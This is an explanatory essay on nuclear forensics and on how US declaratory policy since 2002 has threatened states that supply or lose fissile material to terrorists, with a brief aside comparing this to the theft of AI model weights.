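# Nuclear forensics and holding states responsible for terrorist use of their material

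## Why the supplier is threatened and not the terrorist

Nuclear forensics is the laboratory analysis of nuclear material, or of debris from a nuclear explosion, to learn where the material came from and what has happened to it since. Investigators use it on material seized from smugglers. Since about 2000 the United States has also wanted to use it for the larger purpose of discouraging nuclear terrorism, by threatening the states from which a terrorist group might get a bomb or the materials for one. In the best-known version of the threat, from October 2006, President George W. Bush said that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to others. The arrangement is odd because the threatened government would not be the one setting off the bomb.

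### Threats against people with nothing to lose

To deter someone is to convince them beforehand that an act is not worth attempting. Robert Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), a Wilson Center study, uses a distinction that the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew in 1959. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards to change what an adversary wants to do, while deterrence by denial limits what it is able to do, for example by locking up the uranium.

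A threat of punishment works only if the adversary has something it would hate to lose and the other side can find and hit it. A government has a capital, an army and its own hold on power, but a terrorist group may have none of these. Bush concluded in a June 2002 speech that massive retaliation means nothing against "shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". Daniel Chivers and colleagues, in the Arms Control Association's *Before the Day After*, add that the attackers may be willing to die once the attack has succeeded. *Can Nuclear Terrorists be Deterred?*, a 2005 conference abstract, describes al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo (the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995) as groups that embrace martyrdom and so may even welcome nuclear retaliation.

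This claim applies to some terrorists but probably not to all of them. Litwak recalls that until the 1990s most Western experts thought groups such as the Provisional IRA would avoid mass killing because it would turn the public against their cause. Those groups did have something to lose. So does a group that holds land, as the Islamic State did in Iraq and Syria when Litwak was writing. But American aircraft were already bombing it, so threatening to bomb it would have added very little. Litwak's remedy was to take the territory away, which is denial. Patrick Morgan, a scholar of deterrence, writes in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* that new legal duties on states could change how deterrence works, but he still treats the difficulty of deterring deeply motivated terrorists as a constant.

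### Why the bomb leads back to a state

The physicist Michael Levi pointed out a gap in Bush's argument in an essay also titled *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Terrorists cannot build a nuclear weapon without getting fissile material from a state source, whether by gift, purchase or theft, so the state can be threatened even if the group cannot.

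Fissile material here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, now usually by spinning uranium in gas form through long series of centrifuges. Most power reactors need only a few per cent of uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and bomb designers prefer about 90. Centrifuges that have made reactor fuel can continue enriching uranium to these higher levels.

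Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and the operators must then remove the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Producing plutonium for a bomb therefore requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

One bomb needs only 15–30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 5–10 kilograms of plutonium, according to Litwak; Levi compares the lumps of metal to a cantaloupe and a grapefruit. But making the material takes a very large plant, and even governments struggle with it. Starting in the mid-1990s, Libya paid about $100 million to the smuggling network of the Pakistani weapons scientist A. Q. Khan for some 4,000 centrifuges and drawings of a warhead. Libya lacked the trained scientists to use them, and much of the equipment never left its packing crates. A group working in hiding is unlikely to do better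 than Libya. Aum Shinrikyo gave up on nuclear weapons and turned to germs and nerve gas.

Experts disagree about the next step, turning the metal into a weapon. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a small group without access to secret literature could possibly design and build a crude device. Stephen Younger, a weapons physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought such claims greatly understated the difficulty, since every nuclear state had to solve the design problems by experiment and with resources that few countries had. The CIA judged in October 2001 that al Qaeda could make a crude device if it could obtain fissile material. This dispute matters less for deciding whom to threaten, because both sides assume that terrorists would have to get the material from someone else.

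That makes the list of possible origins short. Nine states have nuclear weapons. In 2016, Litwak counted 26 states with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks, down from a Cold War peak of 57. His *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* (2017) gives the figure as 22.

Nuclear material is much harder to intercept once it has left its store. At a closed Senate hearing in 1946, a senator asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the first atomic bombs, what instrument would find one hidden in a city. He said a screwdriver, meaning that someone would have to open every crate. A later government study, nicknamed after his remark, concluded that detection over wide areas was not feasible, although instruments at ports of entry could pick up kilogram quantities. The state's own storeroom is therefore the best place to stop a nuclear theft, and only the state can guard it.

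None of this applies to a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. Hospitals and industry all over the world use suitable material, such as caesium. Litwak considers a dirty bomb much more likely than a nuclear one but much less deadly.

### Transfer and leakage

Nuclear material can leave a state in two ways. In a transfer, the state deliberately gives away or sells a weapon or material. In leakage, it loses them through theft, insiders or carelessness, without any decision by the government. Litwak lists a group building its own bomb as a separate path, but if the group uses stolen material, the state's responsibility is the same as for any other leak.

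A threat of punishment applies directly to a transfer, since someone in a government has to decide to make it. Litwak thinks governments have strong reasons to refuse anyway. A ruler who gives a bomb to a terrorist group loses control of his most valuable weapon and risks his regime if someone traces it. Iran could have given chemical weapons to Hezbollah, the Lebanese group it sponsors, but did not. Litwak makes an exception for North Korea, which is poor and has sold nuclear goods before. It sold Libya uranium gas for centrifuges in 2001, and it sold Syria a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Both buyers were states, so these sales don't show whether North Korea would sell to terrorists.

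The threat of punishment deters only regimes that believe they can still avoid it, so it may not deter one that expects to fall anyway. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein might help Islamist terrorists attack the United States with unconventional weapons if he became desperate enough.

Litwak regards leakage as the more likely route. He cites estimates of 679 tons of highly enriched uranium and 128 tons of plutonium in Russia, spread over many sites, and notes that the Russian nuclear agency fired 276 managers and executives over corruption charges between 2009 and 2012. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had confirmed at least 20 cases of theft or loss of these materials, but none involved a militarily significant amount. These cases are good evidence that material gets out, though they only weakly suggest that enough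 for a bomb ever has.

A government does not decide to let nuclear material leak, so a threat can deter leakage only indirectly. A government that fears blame for a theft may spend more on guards and locks, and Litwak hopes that the threat of punishment would in this way help deny terrorists the material. Whether carelessness should be punished at all is disputed. Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial also conflict. Litwak points out that if Pakistan lets Americans help secure its arsenal, it may give them the information that later identifies Pakistan as the source.

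Outsiders can find it hard to tell a deliberate transfer by a state from a leak it did not authorise. Khan's network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea over some 15 years, and when he confessed on television in 2004, he said his government had not authorised it. Many specialists on Pakistan doubted that this was the full account. Chivers and colleagues expect the same difficulty after an attack, since even a guilty state would say that thieves had taken the material.

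### Identifying material and assigning responsibility

Attribution, the judgement of who is responsible, requires much more than identifying the material through forensics. *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, in The National Interest, quotes an American strategy document that defines attribution as "the rapid fusion of technical forensic data with intelligence and law enforcement information".

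A laboratory may find that a plutonium sample matches the output of one particular reactor by comparing signatures, which are measurable properties such as the proportions of different isotopes (variants of an element that differ in weight). Even an excellent match does not show whether the government sold the plutonium or a guard stole it. The country with the reactor may also no longer have owned the plutonium, because states have traded nuclear material for decades. Chivers and colleagues therefore suggest that the "last legal owner" may matter more than the producer. Spies and police have to fill such gaps. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the real strength of American attribution is day-to-day intelligence gathering, and they admit gaps in the forensics.

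### The four conditions

The warning is part of declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about how it would respond to an act, as distinct from what it plans or does. Four conditions must hold for the warning to change a supplier's behaviour.

1. The supplier has heard the warning and understands that it covers what the supplier is doing, or failing to do.
2. The supplier expects the United States to find the source of the material.
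3. The supplier expects the United States to judge it at fault.
4. The supplier expects a response, and one that costs more than the sale brings in or the guards would cost.

All four are about what the supplier believes. Even an excellent laboratory deters no one if nobody abroad knows about it, which is why Levi and Litwak both want the United States to publicise what it can do. Suppliers might also be deterred rather well by a laboratory they overrate.

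All four conditions must hold for the supplier to be punished, so their probabilities multiply. If a supplier puts each condition at 80 per cent, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of punishment after an attack is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If it puts any one of them at 10 per cent, the total cannot exceed 10 per cent, so money spent on a better laboratory is largely wasted when the supplier's doubt is about the response.

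The threat can deter even when the chance of punishment is low, because the size of the punishment also matters. If *p* is the chance of punishment after an attack and *C* is the supplier's loss from it, a seller who is sure that the buyer will use the bomb faces an expected loss of *pC*. If the punishment would end the regime, even a modest *p* may make that loss outweigh any price. A careless government faces a much weaker version of the same threat. If better guards would cut the chance of a theft that ends in an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, they would reduce the government's expected loss by 0.005 × *pC*, which is 1/200 of the seller's expected loss. These numbers are made up, but the gap in scale is real, and it is a reason to expect the threat to work better against transfer than against leakage.

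Levi thought in 2004 that the second condition was the one not yet met and that scientists could meet it. He was fairly confident about the fourth, provided that the threat applied to an actual attack. North Korea, with more than 10,000 artillery pieces ready to fire on Seoul, might doubt that Washington would punish it for a bomb intercepted in transit, but few would doubt American resolve after an explosion in an American city. Others were less hopeful about the whole scheme. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) supports building the best possible attribution capability, if only to guide the response to an attack, but treats the prospects for deterrence as uncertain and cautions against a doctrine that relies heavily on it. Chivers and colleagues also distinguish the ability to trace material from the means of communicating a finding credibly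 and acting on it.

### Model weights

A similar question arises with artificial intelligence. Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that make it work, can run and alter the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights, points out that they hold the whole investment in training in a compact form that a thief can reuse at negligible cost. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. If weights are stolen, the thief may be anonymous or protected by a foreign state, while the developer is easier to find. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest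 general-purpose models to protect them from theft.

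## Wording the warning: US statements since October 2006

A warning deters a supplier only if the supplier thinks it applies to what he is doing, which depends partly on its wording. US officials drafting a warning have to decide whom to address, which act triggers a response, whether that act must be deliberate, and what consequence to name. They have changed all four since 2002, though not always to make the threat tougher.

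### Before North Korea's test

In December 2002 the US threat was aimed at those who used the weapons. In the White House's *National Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), which covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the government claimed a right to answer with "overwhelming force", drawing on "all of our options", if anyone used such weapons against the United States, its troops overseas or its allies and friends. That sentence does not cover a government that sold a bomb but took no part in the attack. Another passage calls for American forces to be ready to act against "the source of any WMD attack", which could be stretched to cover a supplier.

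The journalist Wade Boese reported in *U.S. Issues Broad Threat to WMD Accomplices*, a 2008 article for Arms Control Today, that the words "all of our options" had replaced the classified original's "including potentially nuclear weapons." Earlier administrations had made similar hints, but the Arms Control Association noted that the Bush administration was now stating them as official policy.

In May 2006 Bush's senior advisers discussed a much wider warning. David Sanger and Thom Shanker described the meeting a year later in a New York Times article, which the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007) reprinted. The proposal was to tell every country that if a nuclear weapon exploded on American soil and investigators traced it to that country's stockpile, the United States would hold the country "fully responsible". The wording had no test of intent, so a state that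 had lost the material to thieves would have been as responsible as one that had sold it. None of the later official warnings explicitly went that far.

The phrase "fully responsible" was deliberately vague. It could have meant a nuclear strike or, far more likely, a non-nuclear military or diplomatic response. The meeting ended without a decision, and the difficulties that Sanger and Shanker report were about which countries the warning would cover. Talks still offered some hope of stopping Iran's nuclear programme, and a warning to Iran might have suggested that the United States was preparing to accept an Iranian bomb. A general warning would also cover Russia and Pakistan, partners that the United States would rather not threaten. Both had nuclear weapons and imperfect safeguards, and the advisers were unsure that anyone would believe such a threat against them.

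The White House's *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism*, published that September, extended the warning to some suppliers. It threatened terrorists and "those who aid or sponsor a WMD attack" with an overwhelming response. Aiding or sponsoring normally implies intent, so the threat probably did not cover a careless custodian (the state, agency or firm that holds the material). The response still depended on "any use of such weapons". The White House also promised to publicize America's ability to find the source of an attack.

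### North Korea, October 2006

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on the night of 8 October, Washington time. Bush (2006) responded the next morning in *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test*, before his government had confirmed the test. He said that if North Korea transferred nuclear weapons or material to another government or a group, he would consider it a "grave threat" to the United States. He would hold North Korea "fully accountable of the consequences of such action".

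By naming only North Korea, Bush avoided the difficulties that had stalled his advisers in May, because he did not threaten a partner or mention Iran as a possible supplier. A senior official told Sanger and Shanker that after the missile launches and the test, "we finally decided it was time". Other officials thought the warning credible partly because international inspectors had kept samples from North Korea's programme.

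The trigger was also different from May's, because it was now a transfer, which is a deliberate act, and no bomb had to go off. A sale to another government counted as much as a sale to al Qaeda. But Bush spoke only of "weapons or material", and a reactor, such as the one North Korea was helping Syria build, is arguably neither. It was also unclear what holding a state accountable for "the consequences" would mean if the navy stopped the shipment and there were no consequences.

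Bush addressed some of this nine days later, in an interview reported in ABC News' *Bush Accepts Iraq-Vietnam Comparison* (2006). He said that if intelligence showed a weapon was about to leave North Korea, the United States would stop the transfer and deal with the ship or aircraft. He said only "means necessary" about punishment. The Associated Press' *Bush warns N. Korea* (2006) reports that he refused to describe the retaliation more specifically than "a grave consequence".

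The interview widened the range of possible punishments. George Stephanopoulos, the interviewer, observed that Bush had used the phrase "grave threat" only once before as president, about Iraq before he invaded it. That precedent pointed to war, but Bush also said that North Korea's leader was already "being held to account" for the test, and the international response so far had been United Nations sanctions. An official in Pyongyang could not have worked out how the United States would punish a sale from wording that fitted both war and sanctions.

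Bush repeated the October warning almost word for word in Singapore the next month, according to *North Korea And Proliferation*, an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

### "Supporting or enabling"

The general warning that Bush's advisers had failed to agree on came in 2008, in a different form. In *Remarks by the National Security Advisor, Stephen Hadley* (2008), delivered at Stanford University on 8 February, Hadley said the president had approved a new declaratory policy. The United States would hold "fully accountable" any state, terrorist group or other non-state actor that was "supporting or enabling" terrorists' attempts to get or use weapons of mass destruction. Hadley named facilitating, financing, and providing expertise or safe haven as ways of supporting or enabling such attempts.

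Hadley's warning was far broader than the one to North Korea. It addressed everyone, covered chemical and biological weapons, and applied even if the terrorists never carried out an attack or obtained a weapon. The State Department told Boese that deterring those who help terrorists acquire such weapons was "a key element". But Hadley's wording covered only help to terrorists, while Bush's October 2006 warning had also covered sales from one government to another.

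Hadley left open whether the help had to be deliberate. "Supporting" suggests that it did, but "enabling" could describe a commander who leaves a storeroom badly guarded. Elbridge Colby, a defence analyst, read "enabling" as perhaps including negligence. Hadley's examples, however, are all actions rather than failures to guard something.

In his second speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Stephen J. Hadley*, Hadley (2008) addressed officials from more than 80 countries on 28 May at a meeting of the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement for intercepting weapons shipments. He went through six tasks, starting with securing dangerous materials and ending with deterrence. Under the first, he said that all nuclear states had a duty to improve their procedures and admitted that the United States had recently found faults in its own. He made the threat only under the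 sixth. He seems to have seen poor security mainly as a problem for governments to fix together, though his words don't rule out punishing it.

The warning was almost the same as in February, except that Hadley added "or individual" to the list of those he was warning. An individual was arguably already a "non-state actor", but naming individuals fits the policy's aim of deterring the people terrorists depend on, such as bankers and smugglers.

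### The posture reviews

After 2008 the warning moved into the Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out each administration's nuclear policy. The 2010 review, under President Obama, kept Hadley's wording almost unchanged, so the policy continued under a president of the other party.

The Trump administration shortened the warning. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* applies it to those who support or enable terrorist efforts to obtain or employ "nuclear devices". It drops the mention of chemical and biological weapons and the list of ways of helping. It adds that a terrorist nuclear attack on the United States or its allies and partners would be an "extreme circumstance" in which the United States "could consider the ultimate form of retaliation".

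"Extreme circumstances" is the established phrase for the only conditions in which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons, so its use in the warning is a clear reference to nuclear retaliation. The phrase appears in both the 2010 and 2018 reviews, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation in Washington, points out that the 2018 review counts many more circumstances as extreme.

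The National Interest describes this statement as perhaps the most aggressive American stance to date and sees little ambiguity in it. That description fits the kind of punishment threatened, but little else. "Could consider" is a weak commitment, and the sentence does not identify the target of the retaliation. The Department also wrote that American nuclear weapons have only a limited role against nuclear terrorism. Helping terrorists is enough to be held "fully accountable", but the Department raises nuclear retaliation only as a response to an attack.

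Officials did not always keep to the exact words. In remarks about the new review that the Department of Defense published, the United States threatened to hold accountable anyone who "supports" terrorist efforts to get or use a nuclear weapon, omitting both "fully" and "enables". The government could drop its own wording without comment, which is a reason not to rely too much on the word "enabling".

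The White House's *National Strategy for Countering WMD Terrorism* (December 2018) again covered all weapons of mass destruction. A White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Is Taking Action*, lists deterring "hostile states and individuals" from assisting terrorists as one of the strategy's aims. The word "hostile" excludes a friendly country with poor security. In a passage of the strategy quoted by The National Interest, the government ties deterrence to attributing such support quickly and accurately. President Biden's March 2023 memorandum, which succeeded the strategy, addressed WMD terrorism and the security of nuclear and radioactive material in a single policy.

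The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the most recent posture review, again names North Korea. It commits the United States to holding the regime "responsible" for any transfers of "nuclear weapons technology, material, or expertise" to any state or non-state actor. This closes some of the gaps in Bush's sentence by covering technology and expertise as well as material, and by holding North Korea responsible for the transfer itself, regardless of the consequences.

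In the same paragraph, the Department warns more plainly that a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States or its allies and partners will result in "the end of that regime". It names no punishment in the sentence on transfers. Since the drafters were specific about an attack, they were probably vague about transfers on purpose.

| Statement | Addressed to | Act that triggers it | Must it be deliberate? | Consequence named |
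|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, December 2002 | Users of the weapons | Use | Not stated, but use normally is | "Overwhelming force", all options |
| Proposal of May 2006, not adopted | Every country | Explosion traced to its stockpile | No | "Fully responsible" |
| White House, September 2006 | Terrorists, and those who aid or sponsor them | Use | Apparently | "Overwhelming response" |
| Bush, October 2006 | North Korea | Transfer to anyone | Yes | "Fully accountable" |
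| Hadley, February 2008 | Any state or non-state actor | Helping terrorists obtain or use the weapons | Unclear ("enabling") | "Fully accountable" |
| Department of Defense, 2018 | Any state or non-state actor | Helping terrorists obtain or use nuclear devices | Unclear ("enables") | "Fully accountable"; after an attack, possibly nuclear retaliation |
| Department of Defense, 2022, on North Korea | North Korea | Transfer to anyone, including of expertise | Yes | "Responsible" |

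### How much to leave unsaid

Supporters of the vague wording call it calculated ambiguity, meaning that a government leaves its response open so that an adversary has to allow for the worst. In both of his 2008 speeches, Hadley mentioned the old right to use "overwhelming force" in one sentence and the new accountability in the next, but he never said that being held accountable could include overwhelming force.

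Boese asked the State Department in June 2008 whether "overwhelming force" might mean nuclear weapons, and the Department declined to answer. It said that the response to an attack could include "diplomatic efforts, seizures of funds, military actions, or the use of overwhelming force". This statement concerns the response to an attack, so it does not settle what would happen to someone who had helped with a failed plot.

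Vagueness of this kind can be useful. Suppose, with hypothetical figures for illustration, that a regime counts sanctions as a loss of 1 and its own overthrow as a loss of 100. If it sees one chance in ten that "fully accountable" means overthrow, and otherwise expects sanctions, its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1, or 10.9. Under an open threat of sanctions, its expected loss would be only 1. Most of the expected loss under the vague threat comes from the small chance of overthrow. This effect disappears if the supplier is sure that the worst will never happen. Russia's leaders could be fairly sure of that, since they could destroy the United States in return.

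Litwak therefore favored different warnings for different suppliers. He told Sanger and Shanker that the message to a state considering a deliberate transfer should be explicit, because such regimes value their survival above everything. He preferred calculated ambiguity about leakage, so that Washington would not commit itself to retaliating against Russia or Pakistan, but some uncertainty might still push them to guard their weapons better.

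Both audiences read the same text, but they may not be uncertain about the same thing. A supplier who knows the warning covers him may still be afraid, even if he is unsure what the punishment would be. The word "enabling" is vague in a less useful way, because a supplier who is unsure whether the warning covers him can decide it is meant for somebody else.

Jean du Preez, a former South African arms control negotiator, doubted that the United States could carry out Hadley's threat. He asked Boese what would happen if an al Qaeda cell in Italy or South Africa turned out to have planned an attack. A cell living in Italy has a haven there in some sense, but nobody expects the United States to bomb Italy in response. Boese also quotes an unnamed former security official who told Defense News in 2006 that "a declaratory policy you can't carry out is the worst thing imaginable". The State Department's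 list partly answers this objection, because seizing funds or demanding arrests in Italy would also count as holding someone accountable. If the phrase is read that broadly, though, it commits the United States to very little.

### The promise to states without nuclear weapons

Du Preez also had a legal and political objection. Since 1978 the United States has given negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. It restated the promise in 1995 and February 2002. According to Boese, these versions made an exception for a country that attacked the United States in association or alliance with a nuclear-armed state. Some analysts and foreign governments thought the December 2002 strategy already conflicted with the promise, because it hinted at a nuclear response to chemical or biological attacks. Du Preez called Hadley's statement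 "a clear abrogation" of the promise. The State Department maintained that the assurances were still valid.

Dean Rust, who had worked on arms issues at the State Department for more than 35 years before retiring in 2005, disagreed with du Preez. He argued that Hadley's words broke no promise because they were "sufficiently ambiguous" about how the United States would hold anyone accountable. He also argued that a non-nuclear country would lose its claim to the assurance if it deliberately helped terrorists get or use nuclear weapons. Doing so would violate at least the spirit of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which such countries agree not to acquire nuclear weapons.

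Rust's first argument works if the old promise is read literally, as a promise about using nuclear weapons. It does less to reassure a country that wants to know it is safe, because the warning's ambiguity is also meant to frighten suppliers. His second argument covers deliberate help with nuclear weapons, but Hadley's warning also applied to chemical and biological weapons and perhaps to carelessness. A country could fail to stop a terrorist financier while keeping all its nuclear promises.

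Later changes brought the texts closer to Rust's position. The assurance in the Department of Defense's 2022 review covers only non-nuclear members of the treaty that are "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations", a condition the Obama administration introduced in 2010. A government that knowingly armed nuclear terrorists would have trouble meeting that condition. In 2018 the Trump administration limited its warning to nuclear devices, which removed the chemical and biological cases. The difficulty remains for a state that is careless but otherwise law-abiding. The assurance now also rules out *threatening* to use nuclear weapons, so an ambiguous nuclear threat against such a state is harder to reconcile with the assurance than it was in 2008.

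The assurance never protected North Korea, Pakistan or Russia, which have nuclear weapons, so the dispute is about countries without them that hold highly enriched uranium or plutonium for civilian purposes.

### Publicity, and the position in 2026

Colby liked the ambiguity about punishment but objected that the warning had not been publicized enough. In the Washington Examiner's *The New Deterrence*, written after Hadley's first speech, he argued that a threat has to be known to the people it is supposed to deter. Hadley had spoken at a closed meeting in California. A spokesman for the National Security Council said the administration had made no further public announcement, though it might have sent private signals. Colby wanted the message to reach passport forgers, couriers and corrupt border guards from the Pakistani-Afghan border to Hamburg.

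The White House released the text of Hadley's speech three days after he gave it, and in May he had a much better audience for the warning, which included about 80 governments. The warning probably reached foreign ministries this way, but it was unlikely to reach border guards.

Eighteen years later, the warning is, if anything, less prominent. Henry Sokolski of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, observed in February 2026 that neither the 2025 National Security Strategy nor the new National Defense Strategy mentions the spread of nuclear weapons. He blames a habit of handling countries case by case, which he traces back about 16 years, a period that includes administrations of both parties. He wants governments to agree in advance on penalties for any state that breaks its promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would be a different kind of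 warning, with the same terms for every state and the punishment specified.

Leaving an earlier threat out of a strategy document does not cancel it, but a supplier who reads only the latest documents may never come across it.

Colby is now the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy and is leading a review of American nuclear strategy. The Pentagon chose this review in place of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). On 5 August Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, previewed the results at a conference near Omaha. They want more options for limited nuclear war, which probably means more short-range weapons. They also confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

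It is unclear whether the two men meant to include the warning about terrorists. Liang discusses their remark in connection with when the United States might use nuclear weapons first, and reports nothing from either man about terrorists' suppliers. If "declaratory policy" has its usual broad meaning, the warning stands, because Hadley introduced it under that name and the Pentagon printed it in a posture review. If they were speaking only of nuclear use, their statement confirms at most the 2018 sentence about "the ultimate form of retaliation" and neither confirms nor withdraws the rest of the warning. The more practical worry is that the government decided in 2026 not to write a posture review, which had been a regular place to repeat the warning in public since 2010.

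## Deciding whom the warning covers: deliberate suppliers or careless custodians too

The American warnings since 2006 clearly apply to a government that sells terrorists a bomb, but officials have never said plainly whether the warnings also apply to a government that loses one to thieves. Bush's advisers left the question undecided in May 2006, and Hadley left it open two years later by using the word "enabling".

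A warning limited to deliberate suppliers would in practice apply only to North Korea. Michael Levi, whom Litwak quotes, thinks no other nuclear state's leader has any meaningful reason to give terrorists a bomb. Theft is likelier than deliberate supply and is a risk in more countries. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11*, the badly secured sites are mainly in Russia and Pakistan, so a warning that covered theft would threaten two countries whose help the United States needs to prevent it.

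Carelessness also varies. A minister may know that a scientist is selling centrifuge parts and do nothing about it. A government may spend too little on guards, or it may spend plenty and still lose material to a clever insider. Anyone who wants to threaten careless states has to decide which of these governments deserve the threat.

### The case for threatening careless states

In *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006), Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, proposed a policy of expanded deterrence. The United States would threaten the state that terrorists' nuclear material came from, even if that state had not intended the transfer. He thought that ordinary deterrence would not work on groups bent on a nuclear catastrophe, and that eliminating them before they attacked was very risky and often hard to do, so he turned to the states that might be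 the source of their material.

Anders Corr developed a version of this, which he called a negligence doctrine, in *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2005). If the United States could tell whose fissile material terrorists had used, it would retaliate against that state for failing to secure it. Using legal terms, Corr calls the terrorists the "proximate cause" of the explosion and the careless state a "mediate cause", one step further back. He directs the threat at the state because the United States may be unable to retaliate against the terrorists.

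Corr compares the careless state to someone who lends a gun to a child. American courts call this negligent entrustment. An owner who gives a dangerous article, such as a car or a firearm, to a person he knows to be incompetent is liable for the harm that results. In *Morin v. Moore* (2002), which Corr cites, a federal appeals court said the owner must have known, or had reason to know, that the person was likely to use the gun dangerously.

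The comparison with a gun owner supports the general idea that the holder of a dangerous object can be responsible for what somebody else does with it. It fits theft badly because a government doesn't entrust its uranium to the thief. It fits better where a government leaves an unreliable person in charge, as Pakistan arguably did with Khan. The remedy also differs, since a court makes the gun owner pay damages, whereas Corr wants retaliation.

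Graham Allison, a Harvard professor and former assistant secretary of defense, calls his version nuclear accountability. In *Nuclear Accountability* (MIT Technology Review, 2005), he still treated sale and theft differently. Proof of a sale would give the United States a target for retaliation, while proof of a theft would create a demand to secure nuclear material everywhere at once. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Terrorism* (MIT Technology Review, 2008), he asked whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen ones too.

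Allison takes his precedent from the Cold War, when American planners considered what to do if a Soviet missile commander went mad and destroyed an American city without orders. Their standard answer was to destroy one comparable Soviet city, and the Pentagon drew up lists of paired targets. Allison doesn't know whether any president would have destroyed Minsk in return for Minneapolis, but he is sure that the possibility made Soviet leaders more determined to prevent accidental launches.

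This is the best historical argument for punishing a state for something it did not choose, but Allison gives no evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. They also had their own reasons to keep control of their missiles, since an accidental launch could have started a general war. And nobody would have had to work out where the missile came from.

In 2008 Elbridge Colby, who later led the Pentagon's 2026 nuclear strategy review, supported threatening states for negligence. In the Washington Examiner he read Hadley's words broadly and welcomed the policy they implied, arguing that society may demand more of people when the danger is extreme. He compared the policy to quarantines and to European laws that require bystanders to help someone in danger. In a longer article for the Hoover Institution he listed "gross negligence" beside material support, cooperation and complicity. Gross negligence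 is roughly an extreme lack of care, so this version would not cover a government with ordinary lapses. Colby thought American law had already defined these terms well enough to adapt them for use between states. Liang's account of the 2026 review does not mention a threat against negligence.

### Softer versions

Allison would treat a state more leniently if it had taken proper care. He proposed an alliance against nuclear terrorism, led by the United States and Russia, whose members would guarantee that thieves could not reach their weapons and materials. Members would have to show each other enough of their security arrangements to make this guarantee credible, and deposit samples of their material in a shared library. In return they would get intelligence, security technology and, after an attack, medical and clean-up help. If thieves still succeeded, a member that had met the standard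 would be "judged less negligent".

He would also vary the punishment. Threatening Russia with nuclear retaliation would not be credible, so he suggested that financial reparations might be more realistic than force, even for states that knowingly let material go. For North Korea, however, he wanted a warning that any of its weapons exploding on the territory of the alliance or its allies would bring "a full retaliatory response". Read literally, that warning covers a bomb stolen from North Korea as well as one it sold.

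Debra Decker's *Who Pays When the Bomb Goes Off?* (Foreign Policy, 2006) proposes compensation as the main remedy. Every state with nuclear facilities, including France, Russia and the United States, would be liable for the harm its lost material caused. It would compensate the victims' families and pay for rebuilding, over many years if necessary. Decker cites Libya's payments for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, as a precedent. Because one of Libya's own agents carried out that bombing, the case shows that a state can be made to pay for terrorism, but it is little evidence that a state can be made to pay for carelessness.

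Demanding compensation solves one problem with Corr's doctrine, which is that few people would believe an American president would bomb Moscow because a Russian guard took a bribe. They might believe that he would demand money from Russia, though collecting it could be difficult.

### What better guards are worth to the custodian

Whether any of these threats would improve security depends on how the gain to the custodian compares with the cost. Suppose a government is considering a package of alarms, stricter inventories and background checks. Let *p*₀ be the yearly chance of a leak without the package and *p*₁ the chance with it. Let *a* be the chance that the United States traces the resulting attack to this government (attribution), *r* the chance that it responds once it has done so, and *L* the government's loss from the response. If every leak ends in an attack, the threat alone makes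 the package worth buying when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *a* × *r* × *L* > yearly cost of the package.

In an illustration with invented figures, the package cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of attribution is 0.8, the chance of a response is 0.25, and the loss is $100 billion. Each leak then carries an expected penalty of $20 billion (0.8 × 0.25 × $100 billion), so cutting the yearly risk by 1.5 percentage points is worth $300 million a year.

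If the government thinks a response is less likely and puts *r* at 0.1, the same package is worth only $120 million. The package costs $200 million a year, so the government buys it in the first case but not in the second. The choice changes when *r* is one in six. The two cases differ only in the government's opinion of American resolve.

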